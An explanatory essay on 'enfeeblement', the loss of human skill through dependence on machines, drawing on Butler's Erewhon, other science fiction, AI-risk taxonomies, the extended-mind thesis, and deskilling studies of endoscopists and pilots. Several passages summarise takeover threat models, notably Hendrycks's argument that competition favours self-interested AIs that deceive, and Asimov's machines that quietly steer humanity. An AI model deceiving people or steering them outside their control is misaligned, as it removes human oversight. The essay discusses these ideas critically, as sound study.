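# The fear that humans will stop thinking for themselves, in science fiction and in debates about AI

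## What the fear is and how it differs from fear of a machine revolt

Enfeeblement is the loss of human skill, knowledge or judgment through reliance on machines. Writers have worried about it since the age of steam, and science fiction usually depicts it as a future of comfortable people who cannot repair things, calculate or make decisions for themselves. Since about 2020, researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have listed it among the serious risks, often mentioning the Pixar film *WALL-E*. Unlike a machine revolt, enfeeblement doesn't require machines to be hostile or even to malfunction.

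People tend to confuse the fear of enfeeblement with three other fears about machines. The first is revolt, in which machines turn on their makers, as the robots do in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot". The second is extermination, which could happen without a revolt. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a review of arguments about machines that surpass human intelligence, dismisses the robot uprising as fantasy and locates the danger in machines being indifferent to humans, as humans have mostly been to less intelligent species. The third is oligarchy, in which a few people rule everyone else through machines that obey them perfectly. In enfeeblement the machines also do as people ask, but people get worse at living without them.

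The differences matter because testing a machine's conduct can reveal a revolt in the making, but detecting enfeeblement requires testing people. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) turns scenes from science fiction into multiple-choice questions about what a machine should do next. In the scene for Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*, it is preparing a nuclear strike against its creators, and a bad answer is easy to recognise. In the scene for WALL-E, a robot that compacts rubbish, he discovers a green sprout in a boot. A robot could answer the sprout question perfectly and the film's human passengers would still be helpless.

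Enfeeblement also differs from disempowerment, the loss of people's influence over their own lives or over society, which can happen to people whose abilities are intact. A fully automated economy, for example, could take away all of workers' bargaining power without making them any less skilled. But enfeeblement can cause disempowerment. People who cannot grow food, keep accounts or judge a policy without a machine must accept whatever terms the machine's owner offers, and here the fear of enfeeblement overlaps with the fear of oligarchy.

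Some authors keep the two fears apart. *Gnirut* (2018), an essay on what automation leaves for humans to do, first hopes that the system will not "go *Skynet* on us" and then separately asks whether people will end up fat, lazy and possibly happy like the humans in *WALL-E*. Survey respondents may not separate the fears as clearly. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, asked people about 16 AI concerns and ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits behind many answers. A single factor accounted for about half the variance, so people who worry about one thing tend to worry about the rest. That fits a general unease about AI, but it does not prove that respondents cannot tell one danger from another.

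### The stories in order

The complaint is older than machines. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus the art of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that people who learn to write will stop exercising their memory because they will rely on marks outside themselves, and that they will seem to know a great deal while knowing very little. Psychologists now call this cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid, such as a notebook or a chatbot, for mental work one would otherwise do oneself. Thamus may well have been right about memory, but few readers would give up writing to get it back. Whether losing a skill is harmful depends on what the skill was for and what people got in exchange.

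Fiction about machines took up the complaint in the nineteenth century. The main works are these:

- 1863: Samuel Butler, in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, predicts that people will become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people.
- 1872: Butler's novel *Erewhon*, about a country that destroyed its machines for fear of them, adds the worry that dependence on machinery will make the human race degenerate.
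- 1895: H. G. Wells, in *The Time Machine*, sends a traveller to the year 802,701, where the pretty, feeble and incurious Eloi live in idleness above ground.
- 1909: E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" shows people in underground cells who depend for everything on one Machine, which breaks down.
- 1934: John W. Campbell's "Twilight" describes the last age of humanity, in cities that run themselves.
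- 1947: Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" has robots so devoted to human safety that they leave people almost nothing to do.
- 1950: Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" imagines machines that manage the world economy and quietly steer humanity for its own good.
- 1952: Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* gives automated industry to an elite of engineers and managers, and leaves most other people provided for and useless.
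- 1958: Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" takes place in a society so used to computers that a man who can multiply on paper astonishes the generals.
- 1965: Frank Herbert's *Dune* looks back on the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt thousands of years earlier that ended in a ban on thinking machines.
- 2008: *WALL-E* puts the descendants of Earth's population on a spaceship where machines carry, feed and entertain them.

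The traveller in Wells's *The Time Machine* forms two theories about the Eloi, and the second contradicts part of the first. At first he sees no workers and no dangers, and concludes that humanity has conquered nature so thoroughly that strength and intelligence stopped being useful and faded. Then he finds the Morlocks, who live underground, tend the machinery and come up at night to eat the Eloi. He now supposes that the Eloi descend from the owners of his own century and the Morlocks from its labourers. The leisured class grew weak because others did its work, and it eventually lost its mastery, so that its descendants are now the Morlocks' livestock. The Morlocks keep the machines going out of something like habit. The story deals with oligarchy more than the other early stories do.

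Campbell's "Twilight", which he published under the name Don A. Stuart, has no predators. A time traveller from the year 3059 lands seven million years further in the future. The machines work flawlessly, even in cities where nobody lives any more, and the few remaining people are gentle and sad and do not understand them. Above all, these people have lost their curiosity. Before he leaves, the traveller sets the machines to building a machine that has it. Forster used a breakdown to expose his characters' helplessness, but in "Twilight" people have declined even though nothing breaks. Campbell moved even further from the idea of a machine revolt in "The Machine" (1935), where a thinking machine that has looked after a whole planet concludes that its care is ruining the inhabitants and leaves so that they can learn to live independently.

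This list includes two different processes. *The Time Machine* and Butler's *Erewhon* rely on heredity. Once machinery or comfort protects the weak, natural selection stops favouring the strong, and the species changes over many generations. "The Feeling of Power" relies on disuse. Nobody practises arithmetic, so nobody can teach it, and the knowledge is lost even though human brains haven't changed. Disuse takes a generation at most, and it is nearly always the process at issue in modern arguments about AI.

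There is good evidence that Forster drew on earlier writers. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of the idea of evolving machines, point to his essay on Butler's *Erewhon*, "A book that influenced me", which he reprinted in 1951. Forster also said that he wrote "The Machine Stops" as a reaction to one of Wells's heavens. The evidence for George Eliot is less clear. A chapter of her last book, from 1879, discusses machines that reproduce and the human decay that might follow. Butler thought she had taken it from him, but Taylor and Dorin call the reality more complicated. Campbell, who wrote "Twilight", edited *Astounding Science Fiction* when it printed Williamson's story and "The Evitable Conflict", so he at least handled those manuscripts. For the other works, the evidence of influence is mostly resemblance.

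*Erewhon* also contributed to the fear of a machine revolt. Around 1951, Alan Turing cited the novel when he raised the prospect of machines taking control. Taylor and Dorin found that takeover was the most prominent theme in the early writing they surveyed, and that human degeneration was one of several others. However, they looked for machines that reproduce and evolve, and such a search will find more machines that conquer people than machines that look after them.

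### How a hope turns into a fear

The best-known attempt to sort such stories comes from Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and arranged what they found in four pairs, each a hope with a matching fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: loss of one's identity |
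| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on their owners |

Control links the hope and the fear in each pair. A machine that frees a person from work also makes that person unnecessary, and whether this feels like liberation or dismissal depends largely on who decides. Cave and Dihal think the hopes are unstable because the conditions needed to fulfil one also make the matching fear possible. Their corpus consists of English-language Western narratives, so the scheme can't be assumed to describe what people everywhere imagine.

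Enfeeblement has no row of its own. It goes a step beyond obsolescence, because people become unable to do the work as well as unneeded for it. A clerk replaced by a computer can still add up a column of figures, but after two generations without clerks, perhaps nobody could. Enfeeblement also stems partly from gratification, since people whom machines please in every way have little reason to practise anything difficult.

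In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people about the scheme's eight narratives, in an online survey weighted to represent the UK population. Obsolescence was the most familiar narrative; 55% had come across it, compared with 44% for uprising. It was also among the most worrying. Obsolescence and alienation each concerned 51% of respondents, while uprising concerned 45%. Ease, the hopeful counterpart of obsolescence, was one of only two narratives that excited more people than it worried (29% to 13%).

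The 51% can't be read as a measure of the fear of enfeeblement, because the statement shown to respondents combined at least three worries. It said that AI might make people "over reliant on machines" and also replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising. A respondent who feared only for her job would have given the same answer as one who feared only that his children would never learn to think. Cave and colleagues admit that an oversight blurred obsolescence with alienation.

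### Enfeeblement in lists of AI risks

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a report on how AI could lead to human extinction, lists the fear as "human enfeeblement", in which people become physically or mentally weaker through assistance or interference from AI systems. Critch and Krueger class it as a hazardous social condition, something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one. People and institutions whose decision-making has decayed may mismanage the dangerous technologies they inherited, including AI powerful enough that nobody could stop its effects. In the preceding entry, economic displacement, people can lose their leverage in trade without becoming any weaker, because companies that run without humans outcompete the human ones.

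Critch and Krueger also want agreed measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills, tracked over time alongside physical health, so that a broad decline would be noticed and treated as a warning. In 2020 they judged most of the relevant research, on the internet and media, to be observational rather than experimental, making it hard to establish causes.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, brought the term "enfeeblement" to a wider audience. Its researchers gave it a separate entry in their 2022 list of speculative hazards and used *WALL-E* to illustrate it. Their 2023 overview of catastrophic risks instead placed it among the effects of competition, in which firms hand over more and more work to AI because their rivals do.

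*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), defines enfeeblement more broadly, as "the gradual erosion of human capabilities and agency through overdependence on AI systems". It treats enfeeblement separately from misuse, where people do harm with AI on purpose, from misalignment, where an AI system pursues something its makers did not want, and from power concentration. Grey and Segerie describe a spiral in which each decision to delegate a task is sensible on its own, but the unused skill fades and the next decision to delegate gets easier. People may also lose the ability to notice when a machine's advice is bad. Past some threshold, they argue, the process becomes practically impossible to reverse, even if everyone can see the danger.

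The argument depends mostly on that last claim, but Grey and Segerie do not estimate where the threshold lies or show that one exists. Their definition also links capabilities and agency, though a person can lose one without the other. A pilot who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but kept her freedom. ARCHES treats weakness as important because it might help to bring about extinction, while Grey and Segerie treat dependence as bad enough by itself.

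### Whether stories count as evidence

A sceptic may object to how often a cartoon turns up in this literature. The classic statement of the objection is *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, which describes the fallacy of drawing conclusions about the real world from things an author made up for a story. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003.

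Yudkowsky complains that people treat *The Terminator* as a precedent, as though its events had happened on some other planet, even though he grants that nobody takes it for a prophecy. He thinks this does damage, partly because storytellers choose what is fun to watch, which rules out sudden extinction. A forecaster can also assign probabilities to many outcomes and admit ignorance, but a novelist must choose one course of events and fill it with detail. People then refer to all those details by a short label, as if they were a single claim. Worse, someone who starts by asking "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped the hard part, which is finding reasons to single out that possibility from countless others. Yudkowsky once caught himself defending a view about technology by citing a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had lost most of his hardware.

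Remembered fictions, he writes, "do your thinking for you". It is Thamus's charge against writing, turned on science fiction.

The objection applies to the stories in the timeline, especially their endings. A slow decline that nobody notices makes a poor ending, so Forster's story closes with a collapse and *WALL-E* with a recovery. Neither ending is a reason to expect a collapse or a recovery in reality. Fiction can also hurt the subject's credibility. Critch and Krueger list association with science fiction among the things that could keep people from taking AI risks as seriously as they should.

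*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) concedes that apocalyptic stories may put people off useful technology, but argues that fiction also lets the public reason about a scenario, which can discredit unfounded fears and give odd-sounding ones some credibility. A story does this best when it sets out a chain of causes in which each link could turn out to be false. Thamus's speech has at least two such links, that people who rely on written notes will remember less without them and that they will overrate how much they know. An experimenter can test both by taking the notes away, and can do the same with a chatbot.

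## Butler's argument that dependence grows by small steps

Samuel Butler described a dependence on machines that grows through many small improvements, each of which looks worth having. People therefore never get the chance King Thamus had to consider writing, and refuse it, before his people took it up. Butler first set out the idea while farming sheep in New Zealand, in "Darwin among the Machines". The Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed it on 13 June 1863 over the signature "Cellarius".

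The letter now appears in *Canterbury Pieces*, a collection of Butler's New Zealand journalism. In the letter, Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life beside the plants and animals. Machinery had advanced from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the day, far faster than any living thing had developed, and Butler concluded that people were building their own successors. He expected humans to survive as well-kept domestic animals, and therefore called for the destruction of every machine. If this was impossible, he argued, that proved the servitude had already begun. This argument is a little too convenient, since nothing could count as evidence against it.

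The comparison between machines and species predates Butler. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about mechanisation and evolution, quotes the American botanist Asa Gray making it in 1860, perhaps for the first time in print. Gray wrote about designs that fall out of use and become "extinct species", while Butler asked what would happen to the people who used the machines.

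In 1865 Butler enlarged the letter for a London paper, *The Reasoner*, and in 1870 a friend suggested that he string his articles together into a book. Butler recalled in his 1901 preface to *Erewhon* that the 1863 letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. In the novel, though, he no longer made the argument in his own voice. The narrator, a young Englishman, crosses a mountain range into an unknown country and learns that its people destroyed their machines about five hundred years earlier. An antiquary gives him a copy of the treatise that started the revolution. Chapters 23 to 25 are the narrator's translation of it, and he admits that he lacks the technical vocabulary and has skipped the pages he found too obscure.

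### The treatise, step by step

The treatise in the chapter *The Book of the Machines* begins with consciousness. Its Erewhonian author imagines someone looking at the earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball. That observer would have wrongly thought that consciousness could never arise there, so the author argues that nobody can be sure machines will never be conscious. Readers tend to remember this part, but the rest of the argument hardly depends on it. The author says that he fears none of the existing machines, only "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". He expects no comparable growth in human abilities.

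In the next chapter, *The Machines*, the author accepts the objection that machines exist for people's benefit and disappear when they stop being useful, but argues that usefulness is how they gain ground: "they serve that they may rule". Species improve because their members compete, and since machines can't compete with one another, people do it for them. Anyone who replaces an inferior machine with a better one prospers, while anyone who doesn't falls behind his rivals and will be uncomfortable, or may even die. People therefore help machines advance just by trying to keep up with their neighbours, even if they don't admire machinery or want it to win.

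People also help machines reproduce. The author answers the objection that a steam engine cannot reproduce by pointing out that red clover can't either without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Machines already make most of the parts of other machines, with human help. People also feed the engines, and he suspects that, counting stokers, colliers, coal merchants and sailors on coal ships, more people already work at tending machines than at tending human beings.

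By this point giving up machines has become dangerous, and the author describes the danger in two ways. In the more famous version, a thought experiment, people lose every machine, tool and scrap of clothing, all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics at once. They would be extinct "in six weeks", apart from a few stragglers who would end up worse than monkeys. The other version, in chapter 25, is more realistic. Steam power has allowed the population to grow so much that there are now far too many people to return to the life they had before steam. Taking it away would be like suddenly doubling the population without any increase in the food supply.

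In this second version, people could become dependent without losing any skills. A nation full of people who know how to plough with horses could still starve without engines. Fading skills drive Grey and Segerie's spiral of delegation, whereas competition and population growth drive Butler's, so his would trap even a highly skilled people. Butler also gives a reason why the trap should become harder to leave, which Grey and Segerie do not: each improvement feeds more people, who then depend on it.

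Finally the author explains why most people will not mind. They will accept any arrangement "which gives them better food and clothing at a cheaper rate", and the change will be so gradual that it never shocks anyone's self-respect. He states this case so well that he has trouble answering it, and his only reply is disgust at the idea that another kind of being will supersede his descendants. He finds this as unbearable as the idea that his remote ancestors were not human. Butler's readers had been arguing about Darwin for more than a decade, and many of them, like Butler, believed this about their own ancestors.

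The argument is weakest where it moves from people depending on machines to machines ruling people. People depend on wheat and wheat depends on farmers, but wheat does not govern anybody. Butler's fictional author says that machines serve only on their own terms, but in a steam engine's case these are just its need for coal, water and oil. A worker obeys terms set by an employer. Butler seems to have noticed the difficulty. His author compares an engine with its driver, who obeys his masters because they give him food and warmth, and then asks whether the people who drive the driver are any freer. The narrator then says he has left out "an obscure argument upon this subject".

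### The ban and the civil war

The treatise ends by demanding that the country halt all mechanical progress and destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years. Its author would have preferred to go back another two hundred, but he is willing to compromise. Butler has the Erewhonians argue for several years over a mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, that the washerwomen were fond of. They finally decide that it is dangerous and set the cutoff at 271 years, just far enough back to include the mangle.

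The civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" lasted many years and is said to have killed half the population. The anti-machinists won, wiped out their opponents, wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and books. But they broke their own principles to win, because they could not neglect machinery while the other side had it. Their professors of Inconsistency and Evasion insisted that they use every known improvement in weaponry, and they invented several new weapons during the fighting.

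Five hundred years after the revolt, nobody in Erewhon wants the machines back. Scholars collect the fragments in museums, much as English antiquarians collect flint arrowheads. The Erewhonians did reverse their dependence, but the harm was close to what the treatise had predicted. Frank Herbert may have had this revolt in mind when he named the Butlerian Jihad.

### The defender of machines

Only one Erewhonian made a serious attempt to answer the treatise. He argued that a machine is a detached limb of the human body rather than a rival creature. A spade lengthens the forearm of the man who digs with it, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. A man's memory "goes in his pocket-book". He called the human being a "machinate mammal", an animal that adds machines to its body.

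Butler took most of this from "Lucubratio Ebria", an essay he sent to *The Press* in 1865, which also appears in *Canterbury Pieces*. In it he corrects "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, for having mistaken machines for living things.

This defender, rather than the enemy of machines, fears that humanity will degenerate, and he blames heredity, not disuse. He thinks machines make people's powers more equal, so nothing weeds out weak bodies any longer, and the human body ends up as little more than a relic attached to its equipment. This worry does not appear in the 1865 essay. It also fits poorly with his claim that only millionaires have a full set of limbs, which implies that people's powers are very unequal. Still, it makes some sense that the defender is the one who raises it, because he sees machines as limbs and can worry about the body they are attached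 to, whereas someone who sees them as a rival species fears for humanity's rank.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave Butler's remark about the pocket-book its modern form in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, remembers the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. In their view, if a process outside the head would count as thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking.

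"The Extended Mind" uses the computer game *Tetris* as a real example. Players can rotate a falling shape in their heads, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds including the time to choose the button. They press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to detect enfeeblement by taking away people's aids. Clark and Chalmers agree that a person will do worse without the aid, but they point out that the same would happen if one removed part of the brain. No one would test Inga's memory that way. By this reasoning, when Thamus's people learned to write, they would have moved their memories into writing rather than lost them.

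Clark has carried the thesis over to chatbots. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) he calls it "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which is close to what Butler's defender believed. But a chatbot differs from Otto's notebook in one important way, and the 1998 paper shows where. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
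- The information is easy to get at.
- He accepts it automatically when he finds it.
- He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth condition is necessary, but it matters a great deal for a chatbot. The third condition means that Otto does not check an entry when he uses it, so the only check is the one he made when he wrote it down. A chatbot's user has never checked its answer to a new question. Without the fourth condition, a machine becomes part of a person's mind as long as the person always consults and believes it, so the most credulous users have the most extended minds. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought that the Internet would probably not qualify, except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, good with them and trusting, a group that is much larger now.

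So an aid that its user cannot check may still extend the user's mind, at least by the first three conditions. Clark and Chalmers would even allow that an accountant might hold some of a person's beliefs. But an aid can be part of a mind and still be wrong. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto's who has written down 51st Street by mistake. The twin's mind extends as far as Otto's, but he walks to the wrong street. He could at least discover the error by looking for the museum, whereas someone who relies on a chatbot for a medical or legal judgment that he could not assess himself may never learn that it was wrong.

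Other philosophers who work with the idea of extended minds share some of this concern. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, argue that generative AI is likely to substitute for students' mental activity and so reduce it. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces a separate term for drawing and writing with generative AI, and lists "creative atrophy" among the risks. Clark told New Scientist that he worries about what happens if online services become unavailable, for instance in a power cut, which is the same worry Butler's anti-machinist had about steam.

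### How seriously Butler meant it

In a letter to Darwin on 11 May 1872, soon after the novel came out, Samuel Butler called the theory that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He kept it in the novel to show how plausible an absurdity can become with a little ingenuity. His target was Bishop Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736). According to the notes to the letter, the bishop compared God's government in the Bible with the order of nature as part of an argument that God created both. In the preface to the second edition, dated June 1872, Samuel Butler hinted at this target without naming it and denied that he wanted to laugh at Darwin.

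There is no reason to think Butler was lying, but he was writing to a man he admired and feared he had offended. The disclaimer fits some parts of the treatise better than others. The clover and the bumblebee are analogies, as is the passage about the low cunning of a potato in a cellar, and these parts fail if analogy is a bad way to argue. The treatise also claims that rivals force each other to adopt machines, that populations grow to fit their food supply and that people get used to gradual change. These claims are not analogies, and a reader can accept them without believing that a steam engine is alive.

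In his 1901 preface to the revised edition, Butler wrote that the view of machines as limbs had led him to a theory of life that he still believed "to be quite sound". If either of the two Erewhonian authors speaks for him, it is the one who defends machines.

The novel also makes fun of the ban. The Erewhonians have lived without advanced machinery for centuries, and they still let others do their thinking. The narrator thinks they are "easily led by the nose" and will give up common sense for any philosopher with a reputation for learning. They destroyed their machines because one such man told them to. In other chapters a prophet persuades them to give up meat, and a later philosopher argues that vegetables have rights too. At their university the Professor of Worldly Wisdom explains that it is not his business to help students think for themselves.

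### Turing, Kaczynski and Joy

In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* for its machine takeover, but he left out Butler's satire and his argument that dependence grows by small steps. No machine actually takes control in the novel, because the inhabitants act first. Turing suggested that machines able to learn would soon outstrip human abilities and take control by being cleverer. He thought that intellectuals would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with them, which is nearly the opposite of enfeeblement.

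The idea that dependence grows by small steps reappeared in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician whose mail bombs killed three people. One passage of the manifesto, published in 1995, considers a world in which machines do everything better than people. Kaczynski expects people to gradually let machines make more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any human to make well and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He does not predict that people will hand over power deliberately or that machines will seize it.

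Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the passage to a wide readership in his 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and it troubled him even before he learned that its author was Kaczynski, who had gravely injured a friend of his. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He argued that researchers should give up certain technologies, chiefly those that could copy themselves.

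Kaczynski's passage does not mention Butler, and he may have reached the idea independently. The two also differ on why people cannot give up machines. In Butler's account there are too many people to feed without them, while in Kaczynski's people no longer understand how to run things, a loss of ability that Butler's treatise did not need. The argument that dependence grows gradually also assumes that nobody keeps an alternative in working order. People could choose to keep one, though this is expensive when their rivals have stopped paying for theirs.

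### Selection among machines

The most direct modern successor to Butler's argument is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that evolution needs only variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, he says, because they differ from each other, developers copy what worked in earlier ones, and some win more users than others. He expects companies and armies that hand work to capable AI to beat those that hold back, and he expects this competition to favour systems that look after their own interests, by deception if necessary. Butler made a similar point about the machines of his own day when he argued that people do the machines' struggling for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar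 reasoning to whole institutions.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They argue that wild animals evolved selfish instincts because nobody was choosing among them, whereas AI systems are more like dogs and cattle, since people decide which ones to keep and can choose the docile ones. They accept that the danger would be serious if AI systems began to reproduce and compete without human supervision, but they deny that market competition alone would make them selfish. Butler had made part of this argument in 1863, when he wrote that usefulness to man does for machines what natural selection does for animals.

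The comparison with dog breeding is a good reply to Hendrycks's prediction that the machines will be selfish, since a breeder who always picks the gentlest dog gets a gentle dog. It is a much weaker reply to Butler, whose Erewhonian author says that the machines bear people no malice. Buyers choose a machine because it is cheap, pleasant and reliable, and they have no particular reason to prefer one that leaves them able to manage without it. If a society always picks the most convenient machine, it gets very convenient machines and comes to depend on them.

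## How skills fade when machines do the work

People in Butler's novel come to depend on machines without having to forget anything, but in Asimov's story "The Feeling of Power" they have forgotten arithmetic. Earth is using computers to fight a long war, everyone carries a pocket computer, and nobody can multiply without one. Myron Aub, a low-ranking technician whose hobby is rebuilding ancient computers, studies how the old machines multiplied and finds that he can do it himself with pencil and paper. A programmer brings him before the generals. When he works out 17 times 23, they check the answer on a pocket computer and suspect a trick.

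The authorities soon find a military use for Aub's discovery. Computers are expensive, so missiles would be cheaper if men who can do sums steered them. Aub, who had only wanted a hobby, kills himself.

The story is a satire, but losing skills through disuse is a serious concern. When a machine does the work, people lose the practice that maintains their skill. As long as the machine keeps working, nobody finds out that the skill is gone, because the answers are still right. This may not hold in a particular case, since some skills last for years without practice, some machines leave people plenty to do, and some people notice that they are getting worse.

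### Losing a skill and never learning it

The generals in the story were never able to multiply, so they are not an example of deskilling, in which a trained person's skill declines because a machine now does the work. A pupil who has a chatbot do her algebra from the first lesson also has no skill to lose yet, though she may end up as helpless as someone who has lost it. Asimov had already written about such children in "Someday" (1956), in which two boys learn computer programming at school but cannot read, because reading and writing have become obsolete.

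Whether someone has lost a skill or never learned it matters in practice. NASA slides on why airline accidents continue list skills that have atrophied separately from general skills that pilots never really had. A pilot who is out of practice needs a refresher, while one who never learned needs teaching from the beginning. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers have to test the same people before and after the machine arrives. To show that people failed to learn it, they can compare beginners who trained with and without the machine, which is much easier to do as a proper experiment. This is one reason the evidence on learners is better than the evidence on experts.

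### Doctors who had worked with AI for three months

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined what happened to this rate at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were in a trial, it switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it.

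The study covered 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared the doctors' unaided work in the three months before the software arrived with that in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations, when people were still getting used to the system.

| Period | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found | Per 1,000 patients |
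|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) | 284 |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) | 224 |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) | 253 |

The first two rows differ by 60 patients in every 1,000. If both groups were equally likely to have adenomas, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors found no adenomas where they would previously have found at least one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, or 16 to 105 patients per 1,000.

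The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, before (62 per 1,000 examinations) as after (63). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. The growths they missed therefore seem to have been mostly less advanced ones, not 60 cancers, though these numbers are too small to rule out a modest increase in dangerous misses.

The 25% detection rate in the bottom row of the table is lower than expected. According to a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points. Doctors who were as skilled as before, examining similar patients, should therefore have reached about 36% with the software. Instead, they did no better than they had without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have overstated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whom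 it had already made worse.

But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. This would lower the figures in both of the later rows, and some of the 60 "missed" patients would have had no adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more people off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma had fallen by about 31%, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody had recorded. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so they couldn't rule out that busier doctors had hurried.

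The fall was also uneven. It was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those centres had just had an unusually good few months. Much of the result depends on the five women among the doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be chance.

Even if the fall is real, lost skill is not the only possible explanation. These doctors had decades of experience, and they still did nearly half of their examinations without the software after it arrived, so they weren't much out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide alone. Such a doctor could still find the adenomas if she tried harder. Researchers could test this by warning the doctors that their rates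 had dropped and measuring how quickly they recovered, since attention can come back in a day but a lost skill takes longer.

### Pilots who could still fly but lost their place

Airline pilots have worked with automation for far longer than three months. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took the automation away piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours in the air. All of them had once learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two still practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that tells a pilot which way to move the controls.)

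The pilots could still fly by hand. On the way in to the airport, using only the basic instruments, they went off course in one of 48 assignments, compared with none of 48 on autopilot. They also strayed from their assigned speed and altitude more often, but the differences could have been due to chance. They had real trouble only in the busiest phase, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments during that phase.

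Navigation went much worse. Casner and colleagues turned off the computer that follows the route and asked the pilots to use radio beacons, which none of them had practised with recently. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune in a beacon, and 15 could fly to it, so they remembered how the equipment worked, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four never set the final approach course printed on their charts, three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after giving up the landing. Only one pilot made no such error.

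The researchers then secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and began making instruments fail. When the altimeter started to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with another altimeter, and 12 drifted off their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 came close enough to stalling to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

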